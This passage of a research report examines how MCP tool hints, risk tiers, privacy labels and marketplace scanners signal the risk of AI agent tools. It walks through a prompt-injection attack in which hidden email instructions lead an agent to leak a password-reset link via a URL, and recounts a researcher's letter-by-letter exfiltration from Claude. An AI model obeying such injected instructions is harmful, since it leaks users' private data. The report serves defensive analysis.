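The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A client that follows them already treats a tool with no hints as destructive, so a hint that the tool is destructive adds little. Only reassuring hints change what the client does, and those are the ones a dishonest developer would fake. The maintainers accept this point about the read-only hint, since a client has no good reason to skip an approval request when the hint comes from an untrusted server.

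Hosmer's argument is weaker for clients that ignore the defaults. If a client normally runs every tool without asking, a destructive hint could make it ask the user first. The client could safely act on that hint whoever wrote it, because a dishonest developer gains nothing by making a tool look dangerous.

### Combining hints with other signals

The Model Context Protocol maintainers also argue that a policy engine can use untrustworthy hints if it compares them with other signals. A policy engine is software that checks each tool call against an organization's rules.

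This defense doesn't work well against a malicious developer. Suppose an organization blocks open-world tools once an agent has read private data, and an attacker falsely marks a tool that uploads files as not open-world. The engine will let the tool run unless another signal shows that the hint is false, such as a network log of the tool contacting an unknown server. The false hint therefore gets the tool past the rule unless the organization can already detect and block that connection, in which case it doesn't need the hint to prevent the theft.

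The defense is more convincing when developers are honest and the danger comes from a confused model or a prompt injection. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the hints, so it may reasonably accept an occasional mistake to avoid approving every search. In that case, most of the benefit comes from knowing the source, the condition Spahr-Summers and Hosmer originally wanted.

Yao and colleagues' study allows a rough test of tool annotations when servers are honest. They paired each of 269 destructive tools from public servers with 25 popular open-source applications and checked whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. After weighting, 60.7% of the pairs required no approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval for all tools except those whose hints marked them as read-only or non-destructive.

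Most of this improvement comes from asking by default rather than from the hints. An application that asked before every call would reduce the share to zero. The hints only reduce unnecessary requests, and in this sample they wouldn't prevent many. Users would have to approve 82.6% of the pairs involving harmless tools, up from 32.5% today, because developers had not marked those tools as safe. However, the sample contained only tools that a program had flagged as possibly destructive, so hints might prevent more requests for obviously harmless tools like email search.

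### What clients do with the hints

According to Anthropic's instructions for connector developers, Claude can run read-only tools without asking for approval on each call, but it always prompts the user for destructive tools. This is the most common use of the hints, though many other clients ignore them.

Yao and colleagues examined the default behavior of 41 open-source clients: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Of these, 32, including all 16 kits, had no approval step for ordinary tool calls. Another seven normally asked the user for approval before each call, and Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. Codex CLI was the only client that decided mainly from the hints, though VS Code, a code editor among the seven, also skipped the request for tools marked as read-only.

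The researchers then tried several clients on a test server with a note-deletion tool that they had marked as destructive. Five clients deleted a note without requesting approval. Both clients they tested interactively, Codex CLI and Crush, showed an approval request. Crush would have shown one even without the label, since it requests approval for nearly every call.

The 41 clients are popular projects, not a random sample, and a user or developer can often turn approval on. Commercial products seem more likely to require approval. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of pairs without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. They relied on documentation for those seven because they couldn't read the code. They also cite a broader study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), which found an approval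 step that blocks the agent in 37.2% of client applications on GitHub.

Users have had little chance to act on the hints directly. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that no client let people filter tools by hint or showed the hints in approval requests. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which restricts an agent to tools that can't change anything, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

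That figure is one of the few that measure what people do with this kind of information, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who only wants an agent to summarize bug reports loses nothing by choosing read-only mode, so some of the 17% may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to risk. The maintainers also don't report how many people knew about the setting.

The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents barely notice annotations, because they see approval requests as friction and rely on sandboxes. But businesses, they say, want more annotations than the protocol offers, because they need something to base their rules on.

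### How often hints are missing

Three measurements from 2026 suggest that roughly half of tools have no hints, although one publisher can shift the result considerably. For the largest, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools in July, from 4,838 servers in the protocol's official registry that clients can reach over the internet. Only 26.0% of the tools had no hints.

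However, one publisher accounted for 45% of those tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Most of its tools seem to be marked as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without this publisher, the share of tools with no hints rises to 47.2%. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the presence of a hint doesn't show that anyone chose it for that tool.

Coverage was worse among servers that people install on their own computers. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 such servers at random in August and managed to start 195. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no hints. In a smaller set of well-known servers that Afsar picked by hand, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so studies of popular servers probably overstate coverage.

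In Afsar's random sample, 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none. A missing hint therefore reflects the developer's habits more than the tool itself. Developers who use hints usually distinguish between their tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hints.

Missing hints matter most on tools that can do damage. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, though their data are compatible with 43% to 88%. Another 20% have the hint but no confirmation step, so their safety depends on clients that mostly ignore the hint.

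Developers rarely declare that a tool is destructive. Only 3.1% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census had a destructive hint that applied. When Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they classified 319 of 1,519 (21%) as destructive. The two samples cover different servers, and Yao and colleagues also counted tools that send messages, so the real gap is probably smaller. Omitting the hint is harmless if the client follows the cautious defaults, but most of the clients they examined don't.

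Platforms can improve coverage by making hints compulsory. Anthropic requires every tool in its connector directory to have a hint, and its *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. Manufacturers in the French supermarket trial faced no such pressure, since they could refuse a label without losing sales.

### How often hints are false

Finding out how many hints are wrong is harder, because someone has to compare each one with what the tool does. No study appears to have done this directly for a representative sample. The nearest figure is the 5.4% left over in Yao and colleagues' simulation, made up of destructive tools whose hints marked them as read-only or non-destructive. The figure rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients when they include destructive tools that their search program missed.

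Neither number is a rate of false labels. Yao and colleagues counted a tool as destructive if it could send messages or move money, whereas the specification defines the term as deleting or overwriting. A developer who marks an email-sending tool as non-destructive follows the specification but still adds to the 5.4%. The researchers also used language models to classify the tools. Two people who checked 60 of the tools disagreed with some of the "destructive" verdicts because the action, such as renaming a project, was reversible or harmless.

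Platforms add to the confusion over criteria. The protocol's maintainers advise developers to mark additive operations as non-destructive, but Anthropic asks for the destructive hint on tools that "modify or delete data". A tool that adds an event to an existing calendar is additive but arguably also modifies the calendar, so its developer could correctly mark it as non-destructive under the maintainers' guidance and destructive under Anthropic's.

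Evidence about written descriptions suggests that some false hints are honest mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of cases. Some descriptions listed abilities that the tools lacked, while others left out effects that the tools had.

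In one example, a tool described as a weather query also saved the city that the user asked about, updated a user profile and reported the query to an analytics service. The developer may not have meant to mislead anyone, since descriptions often go out of date as code changes. But if a developer had added a read-only hint based on that description, the hint would have been false. Shi and colleagues didn't measure the hints, so the 9.93% is not an estimate of their error rate.

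Developers also have a motive to choose a mild label, much as app developers profited from false privacy declarations. A read-only hint removes an approval request, which makes a tool faster and more convenient. The cautious defaults increase this motive, because a client that follows them interrupts users more often when a tool has no hint, and a developer can avoid those interruptions by falsely labeling the tool read-only.

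Some platforms check whether labels are accurate. OpenAI tells plugin developers that incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quoted a notice that one or more hints did "not appear to match the tool's behavior". The developer was asked to justify each hint based on what the tool does.

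Anthropic scans every submitted connector automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. Some connectors then receive a "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. Tools run the same way under either label, so a read-only hint can apparently remove approval requests even if no person has tested the tool. A review can also become outdated, because a server can change its tools later.

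### Proposals for new annotations

The four hints leave out much of what a user might want to know, such as whether a tool reads private data. In March, the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed five proposals for new annotations or related features. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI submitted one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running the protocol in their own products. Others would add individual hints, such as "secretHint" and "unsafeOutputHint".

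The maintainers suggest asking what a client would do differently because of each proposal. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, raised this question as an objection to an early draft of a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience. Each existing hint supports at least one decision, such as whether to ask the user before a call or whether to retry it. A general "high risk" hint would meet the same test if clients agreed to ask the user before every call to a tool with that hint.

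They also suggest asking whether a proposal works only if the annotation is true. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, it should use network controls or a sandbox rather than rely on the developer's promise.

An interest group chartered on April 20 now reviews the proposals together. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI and four active draft proposals. As of November, the group's page on the Model Context Protocol site still listed the original four hints as the existing set and the proposals as under discussion. The group can only make recommendations, and changes to the protocol must go through a separate process.

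The group's open questions include whether hints should be able to change between calls. A tool that saves files is harmless when it creates a new file but destructive when it overwrites an old one, and a fixed hint can't describe both cases accurately. Another is whether to label a tool's results as well as the tool. An email search might return a colleague's message or a stranger's, and a label on each result could help the client decide which to distrust.

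### Labels that the model reads

A client can apply a fixed rule to a hint, but a model that sees a label has to interpret it. Han's experiment showed that models will follow a protective instruction attached to a tool, but not whether they would respond to a simple grade. *PRIVACYSKILLS* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring whether one-word labels on skills kept agents away from private information they didn't need.

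In one of the study's 55 tasks, an agent has to book a ride for a user who has given only a flight number. The agent needs the arrival terminal and has three skills for finding it. It can ask the user, look at a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three give the same answer, so the agent doesn't need to open the account.

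The researchers tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They varied two kinds of guidance, risk labels and a privacy instruction. The labels rated how intrusive each source was, with "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public page and "extreme" for the private account. The instruction was to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive sufficient source. Each model completed 3,300 runs under each main condition, and the researchers rotated the order of the skills so that position wouldn't favor one source.

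| Guidance | Runs in which the agent opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% |
| Labels only | 22.7% |
| Labels and instruction | 14.9% |
| Swapped labels and instruction | 33.8% |

The labels alone reduced confidential access by 7.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. The instruction alone had almost no effect on average, but adding it to the labels cut access to half the original rate. A plausible explanation is that the labels identified the intrusive source and the instruction gave the model a reason to avoid it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the instruction might also have made models notice the labels more.

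The effect varied considerably between models. The labels alone reduced access to the confidential source by 13.3 points for Mistral's model but only 3.6 points for Google's Gemma, which had opened it in 45% of runs without guidance. All five models did best with both kinds of guidance. The researchers also replaced the words with scores of 1, 3 and 10 out of 10. Without the instruction, the scores reduced access by 5.3 points, slightly less than the words did.

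Biéchy and colleagues swapped the two extreme labels to test whether the content of the labels affected models' choices or the labels only served as a reminder about privacy. They labeled asking the user "extreme" and the confidential source "minimal", and kept the instruction to choose the least intrusive source. Confidential access rose from 14.9% to 33.8%, though it should have stayed low if the labels had worked only as a reminder.

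Most of that 18.9-point rise came from losing the benefit of correct labels. With the instruction and no labels, the rate of confidential access was 28.9%, so correct labels had lowered it by 14 points. False labels added another 4.9 points, which left users worse off than if the skills had carried no labels, though not by much on average.

Two models accounted for most of the added harm. Compared with the instruction alone, the swapped labels raised confidential access from 8.3% to 17.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and by 9.1 percentage points for NVIDIA's Nemotron. The other three models changed by less than four points. Those three seem to have used the labels mainly when the labels matched the skills' descriptions.

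A real attacker might have more or less success than the researchers did in this experiment. The tool descriptions remained accurate, so a model could still detect that the source labeled "minimal" required access to a private account. A malicious developer could remove that clue by falsifying the description too. But the researchers also falsely labeled the safest option "extreme", and a developer can't normally relabel someone else's tool.

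The results may not carry over to the most capable models, or to the four MCP hints, which are worded differently. The researchers also tested the labels only when the user was available to answer questions. When the user was unavailable and the agent had no guidance, confidential access rose from 30% to 45%. Nobody yet knows how well labels work when the user is unavailable, as is common when people leave an agent to work alone.

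Letting a model interpret labels gives some protection against false ones. With swapped labels, the models opened the confidential source in about a third of runs, while a client programmed always to choose the source with the mildest label would have opened it in every run. But with correct labels, the models still opened it in about one run in seven, while that client would never have done so.

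## Sorting tools into risk tiers

The four MCP hints describe what a tool does, and each client determines how much that matters. With risk tiers, whoever designs the tiers makes that judgment in advance by assigning every tool a level on one ordered scale. The designer has to decide, for example, whether deleting a file is worse than sending an email, and published scales differ on this.

### Five tools on four scales

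The five-level rubric in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* grades tools by the scope of their impact, how reversible their actions are and how sensitive the data is. Level 1 covers read-only tools with no sensitive access, and level 2 covers minor, reversible actions. Level 3 covers tools that can access sensitive data or make lasting changes. Level 4 is for irreversible actions and system-level permissions, and level 5 is for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy.

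*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each call instead of each tool, from R0 to R3. Read-only calls are R0, and reversible changes with little impact are R1. A call is R2 if it affects money or privacy, or if outsiders can see the result. It is R3 if it destroys something or is hard to undo. A narrow search can therefore get a lower grade than a bulk export made with the same tool.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classifies tools on three separate axes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent. A tool is narrow if it works in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, and general if it gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web. For action tools, Stein also reports the stakes of the occupation the tool serves, based on a US survey that asked workers how their decisions affect other people,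 money or their employer's reputation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the subject with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) lists seven ways to classify tool use: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality (such as text or robot commands), ease of monitoring, and the agent's freedom in using the tool. It also offers a grid that combines a tool's permissions with whether the agent works in a trusted environment, but it doesn't combine the seven classifications into a tier.

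The table applies these schemes to five common tools. An asterisk marks a grade based on an example in the source, and the other grades follow from the source's definitions.

| Tool | Five-level rubric | R0–R3 scale | Stein's axes | NIST permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search email | 3 | R0 | Perception, narrow | Read-only |
| Send email | 4 | R2* | Action, narrow, high stakes* | Constrained write |
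| Delete a file | 4* | R3* | Action, narrow, medium stakes | Constrained write |
| Transfer money | 4 | R2 or R3 | Action, narrow, high stakes* | Constrained write |
| Run code | 4 or 5 | R0 to R3 | Action, general*, medium stakes | Write |

Email search gets the lowest grade on the R0–R3 scale because it changes nothing, but a middle grade on the five-level rubric because an inbox contains sensitive data. The rubric's grade is more useful for someone worried about stolen passwords.

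The R0–R3 scale ranks permanently deleting a file above sending an email, while Stein's stakes rank sending an email higher. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a study from the bank Barclays, also places outbound communication in the highest of its three tiers. A bank has good reason to worry more about a leaked message than a lost file, because it can probably restore the file from a backup.

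Stein's high grade for sending email should be read with caution, because the grade is for a Google Workspace server that also manages permissions. Tools can also have lower stakes than the occupations they are used in. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically help with less consequential parts of the job, such as processing medical images but not authorizing prescriptions.

Tools that run code are the hardest to assign to a risk tier. A fixed tier has to be based on the worst the code could do, and a separate tier for each call requires someone to work out what the code will do. Stein sees the same difficulty with browser tools, which can download either a file the user needs or malware. The risk of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency is much clearer.

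Neither NIST's permissions nor Stein's first two axes distinguish between sending an email, deleting a file and transferring money. Stein suggests that future classifications separate actions by features such as duration, reversibility and consequences.

### How consistently people and models assign the levels

The researchers had three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) grade each tool on the five-level rubric from its name and description. They used the shared grade when all three agreed and the median when the grades spanned two neighboring levels. When the grades were at least two levels apart, the researchers decided the grade themselves.

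The tools came from two collections, and agreement was much higher for Seal-Tools, whose descriptions follow a standard format, than for UltraTool, whose descriptions are more varied and abstract. The models scored 0.856 on Seal-Tools and 0.523 on UltraTool, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Better descriptions might therefore improve the consistency of tiers as much as a better rubric would.

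A human expert then graded 150 of the tools without seeing the existing labels. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. About 62% of all the tools are at level 1 ("safe"), so marking every tool "safe" would have matched the labels about as often as the expert did. Agreement was modest, at 0.362 on a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses.

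Most of the largest disagreements were about tools whose descriptions didn't make clear what access they had to personal, financial or health data. The human gave these tools higher risk grades than the models did. A platform that relied on the models alone would probably understate the risk of some tools that handle private data.

In Stein's study, human validators agreed with a model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, and with its choice of whether a server was narrow or general 72% of the time. It seems easier to agree on what a tool does than on how dangerous it is, although the studies used different tools and numbers of categories.

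### What happened when software ranked tools by risk

The reranking study tested whether risk grades could keep dangerous tools off an agent's shortlist of five. Its software gave each tool a relevance score and subtracted a tenth of the tool's predicted risk score. For example, a tool that scores 0.80 for relevance and 0.90 for risk ends up with 0.71. A safer tool that scores 0.75 for relevance and 0.10 for risk ends up with 0.74, so it ranks higher.

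A stricter version also limited the shortlist to one tool at level 3 or above where possible. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests on UltraTool. The second row also includes a step that shares scores among related tools.

| Ranking method | Share of shortlisted tools at level 3 or above | Shortlists that included a needed risky tool, when the task required one |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 18.8% | 66.0% |
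| Relevance minus risk | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| Relevance minus risk, with limits | 7.3% | 39.7% |

Risky tools became rarer on the shortlist, including those that tasks required. Most of the reduction came from tasks that needed at least one risky tool, where the risky share of the shortlist fell from 47.2% to 17.5%. On the other tasks, that share was only 2.6% to begin with.

The method is more clearly useful when a safe tool would do but similar, riskier tools fill much of the shortlist. In 30 requests designed this way, the share of risky tools was 39.3% with an ordinary search for relevant tools and 11.1% with the strict version of the method, though the strict version ranked the relevant tools less accurately.

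Nobody ran the tools, so the study can't show whether agents caused less harm or still finished their tasks. The researchers inspected six shortlists from the strict version and found 8 of the 16 tools needed. For a request to submit an investment, the shortlist had one of the four tools needed. An agent without the other three might fail, or it might do the job with shell commands, as the models in Han's experiment sometimes did.

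*Do I Need the Cloud?* tested software that decided at each step whether a small model should act or hand over to a stronger one. Adding risk information to the decision did not change task success, which was 82.7% with or without it when the stronger model handled the same share of steps. Wrong actions at R2 or above were slightly less common with it, but only by one step out of 52. The test was too small to show whether the tiers help.

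### Grading the whole agent

A company can also grade the agent instead of its tools. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the ways data can leave. A score of 3 on any dimension makes the agent high risk, as does full autonomy. In one example, an agent that advises on decisions averages only 1.42 but counts as high risk because it may handle regulated data.

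This rule prevents lower scores from averaging out one serious danger, but it could also label too many agents high risk. An agent scores 3 for "system reach" if it can access third-party systems, which is what most connectors are for. Nearly every agent with an outside connector would then be high risk, so one that checks the weather would get the same label as one that moves money.

The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them. Liu and colleagues score a payment agent 1 for its authority to act and rate it medium risk overall. Under their own rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions gets a 3, which would make the payment agent high risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that a grade can go out of date when an agent gets new tools.

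Grading the agent accounts for several tools at once, which a label on one connector can't do. But none of the twelve dimensions covers whether a stranger can supply text that the agent reads, which prompt injection depends on.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three because the untrusted content carries instructions to the agent, which must then read the private data and send it out.

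An email search tool supplies two of the three, because an inbox contains private messages and anyone can write to it. The third can come from a tool that looks just as harmless. Suppose an agent can search email and open web pages, and can't do anything else. Both tools only read, so both are R0, and a client with Codex CLI's default rule would run them without asking. A theft could then go as follows:

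1. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the search tool returns the attacker's message with the rest.
3. The agent follows the instructions and searches for the latest password-reset link.
4. The agent opens a page on the attacker's website, with the reset link added to the end of the web address.
5. The attacker's server records the address and, with it, the link.

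Both tools did what accurate labels would have described. Giving the session the tier of its riskiest tool wouldn't help, because the session would still be R0. It would be level 3 on the five-level rubric, below an agent that can only delete files.

Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had carried out a similar attack on Claude. Claude could open web pages and draw on memories of a user's earlier conversations. To prevent step 4, Anthropic allowed it to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

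Dangerous combinations of tools are much more common than tools that are dangerous on their own. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed by running them that 1,062 had at least one of the three capabilities. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one, and only two had all three. A warning label reserved for tools with all three would appear on only those two, although users could assemble the same combination from hundreds of others. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get.

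Testing every combination of tools isn't practical, and there is no general method for proving that a combination is safe. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an open theoretical problem.

### Three ways to label a combination

A platform could rate each tool by the worst it could do if the agent already had every other capability. Email search and opening web pages would then both be high risk. This works on an installation page, where nobody knows which other tools the user will add, but it could label many tools high risk. In the *Parasites in the Toolchain* sample, the rule would mark 8.7% of tools if it counted only confirmed capabilities, but 46% if it counted every tool that seemed risky from its description. Most users would soon have several tools with red badges and no way to tell which pair was dangerous.

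Labels can also describe a tool's capabilities instead of assigning it a tier. A commenter quoted by the Model Context Protocol maintainers proposed marking whether a tool reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. The client would then keep an agent from using all three capabilities together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model label each tool on five attributes, including how sensitive its operation is and whether its results are likely to contain personal data.

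Someone has to combine the capability labels of different tools to judge their overall risk. Software can do this easily, but people may not. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that users without technical knowledge may not realize that turning on another tool increases the risk.

Scoring a tool's risk by adding up its capabilities can make dangerous tools look safe. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested such a score on 491 samples from a benchmark of attacks that hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions. The software detected capabilities in every sample but rated 92.3% of them low risk, because most had only one or two capabilities.

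The remaining option is to grade the session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session unless it has human supervision or another reliable check. The properties are processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files instead of stealing them.

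Meta's example of an email agent shows the rule's tradeoffs. An agent that read only messages from trusted senders would miss new customers, and one without real private data couldn't manage a real inbox. The third option is to let the agent write only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the message. This keeps the agent useful, but it relies on approval requests, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous one.

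A client can reduce the interruptions by raising the tier only after the agent has read something untrusted, as the open-world hint was meant to allow. An agent that drafts a report from the user's own files would never trigger the higher tier, but an email agent would trigger it almost immediately because it starts by reading the inbox.

Session tiers and capability labels work best together. Each tool could list its capabilities in machine-readable form, and the client could recalculate the session's tier whenever the user switches a tool on. Someone who adds web browsing to a conversation that already has email would learn that the agent can now send out what it reads in their email. A fixed badge can't provide that information, but whether users would act on it hasn't been tested.

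Even a session tier doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because that also depends on the model and its safeguards. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its recent models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package with instructions to download extra files before running a test, where the download itself steals the data. If Anthropic's result holds up, a "high risk" label on every session with the trifecta would exaggerate the danger for those models, though it could still be accurate for a weaker model with the same tools.

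## Scanner verdicts in the skill marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh

A risk tier grades what a tool could do, but it doesn't show whether someone built the tool to steal from its users. Skill marketplaces try to check for this with scanners, programs that inspect each skill for signs of danger. Two marketplaces that researchers have studied closely are ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which the software company Vercel runs for many agents, including Claude Code.

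### Why the marketplaces began scanning

OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and attackers began targeting it almost immediately. In February, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* that the security company Koi had examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about one in eight. Apparently, 335 of these came from a single campaign. Some of the malicious skills included instructions to install extra software that stole users' passwords.

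The security company Snyk also found malicious skills that month, though at a lower rate. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 from the two marketplaces.

In response to such findings, ClawHub began checking every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs. OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would automatically approve benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones, and rescan all active skills daily. OpenClaw called scanning "not a silver bullet", partly because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any known virus.

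Vercel opened skills.sh on January 20, 2026. Less than a month later, Snyk announced in *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) that it would scan the marketplace's skills. Two other security companies, Gen and Socket, also audit them.

### What users see

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub combines its evidence about a skill into a single verdict. VirusTotal checks the skill's files, a static analysis program searches the code and text for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess the skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. In the last step, which OpenClaw calls ClawScan, another language model reviews these results, along with information about the publisher, and decides whether the skill is clean, suspicious or malicious.

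The skill's page shows two labels based on this review. According to ClawHub's *Security Audits*, the audit status ("Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious") indicates how users should respond. The risk level (low, medium or high) reflects how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might therefore get "Review" and "Medium" even though ClawHub found nothing wrong with it.

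ClawHub sensibly separates what a skill can do from whether it seems malicious, but its top risk level, "High", mixes the two. That level covers skills with a lot of power, severe findings or signs of malice, so a user who sees only "High" can't tell whether the skill is powerful or an attack.

Each skill's page on skills.sh shows a separate verdict from each security company, usually "Pass" or "Fail" with a risk level. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the installer also shows the results before it adds a skill. If a skill appears malicious, skills.sh hides it from search results and the popularity ranking, but anyone with a direct link can still reach it and will see a warning.

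Both marketplaces warn users about doubtful skills and take stronger measures against those they consider malicious. ClawHub's block works even if the user never looks at the label.

### Warnings on nearly half of all skills

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that 46.8% of skills on ClawHub and 23% of those on skills.sh had a warning in March 2026. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) found a lower share on ClawHub that month, just over 30%, but many of the skills it counted had no complete scan result. The share stayed fairly stable as the marketplace grew.

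SkillSpector's recommendations are at least as severe. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector recommended "do not install" for 45.8% of them and reported at least a minor issue in 91.4%. ClawHub uses these reports as one input to a skill's overall status, so a skill that SkillSpector labels "do not install" can have a milder status on ClawHub.

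At the end of May, Koc and colleagues counted 25,504 skills with an overall verdict of "suspicious" (37.8%) and 206 with a verdict of "malicious" (0.3%). They describe "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it. One skill labeled suspicious was a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through channels that the description didn't properly disclose.

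A warning on half of all skills could still be useful if the flagged half were much more dangerous than the rest. How well ClawHub's warnings separate dangerous skills from safe ones determines whether they are inflated, as the top grades of the European energy label were.

### Why the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that they rarely flagged the same ones. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. A second scanner's flag would give users some reason to trust a warning, but 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner.

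Most flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others. It flagged 32,856, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and static analysis 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had also flagged every skill that the other two did, at least 71% of the flagged skills would have been flagged by only one scanner. But the scanners also agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair scored above 0.082.

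Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, reply that the scanners disagree because they inspect different things. The table supports this explanation. It shows what each scanner mainly looks for and how many skills it flagged, both among all skills and among those that ClawScan judged suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it looks for | All skills | Suspicious skills | Malicious skills |
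|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware in files | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and excessive powers | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. SkillSpector flagged hardly any of those, but it flagged most of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace needs several kinds of scanner and shouldn't rely on any single one to decide whether to block a skill.

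That conclusion is reasonable, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. ClawScan received the scanners' results before it reached its verdict, so a scanner's result can match the verdict because it influenced that verdict. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the verdicts as the truth about each skill. Low overlap would also occur if the scanners were making different mistakes.

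Scanners can find the same risk in a skill and still disagree about how serious it is. Gen and Snyk both noticed that a skill for managing websites reads pages and logs that strangers may have written, which could expose an agent to prompt injection. According to skills.sh's *vercel-skill* (2026), Gen gave the skill a "Pass" and rated it "Safe" on May 6. Snyk's audit on skills.sh that day rated it "Medium". Published risk scales also disagree about severity, such as whether deleting a file is worse than sending an email.

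A scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues ran several scanners three times on the same skills. In one set of real marketplace skills, SkillSpector's verdict changed at least once for 57.4% of them, and the verdict from Cisco's skill-scanner did for 16.3%. Verdicts on typical skills may be more stable, because the test used a smaller model, Qwen3.6, and many of the harmless skills in this set looked malicious. Verdicts were more stable on most of the other sets.

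### What counts as a correct warning

A warning might mean that a skill is malicious or only that someone should check it. Studies that use the first meaning find that almost all warnings are wrong, while those that use the second find that more than half are right.

Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether flagged skills were malicious. Most skills on skills.sh belong to larger software projects, but scanners usually inspect the skill without the rest of the project. A skill that uploads files may look suspicious on its own but make sense in a project for backing up data. The researchers had a language model compare skills flagged by both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis with each project's documentation and code. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign.

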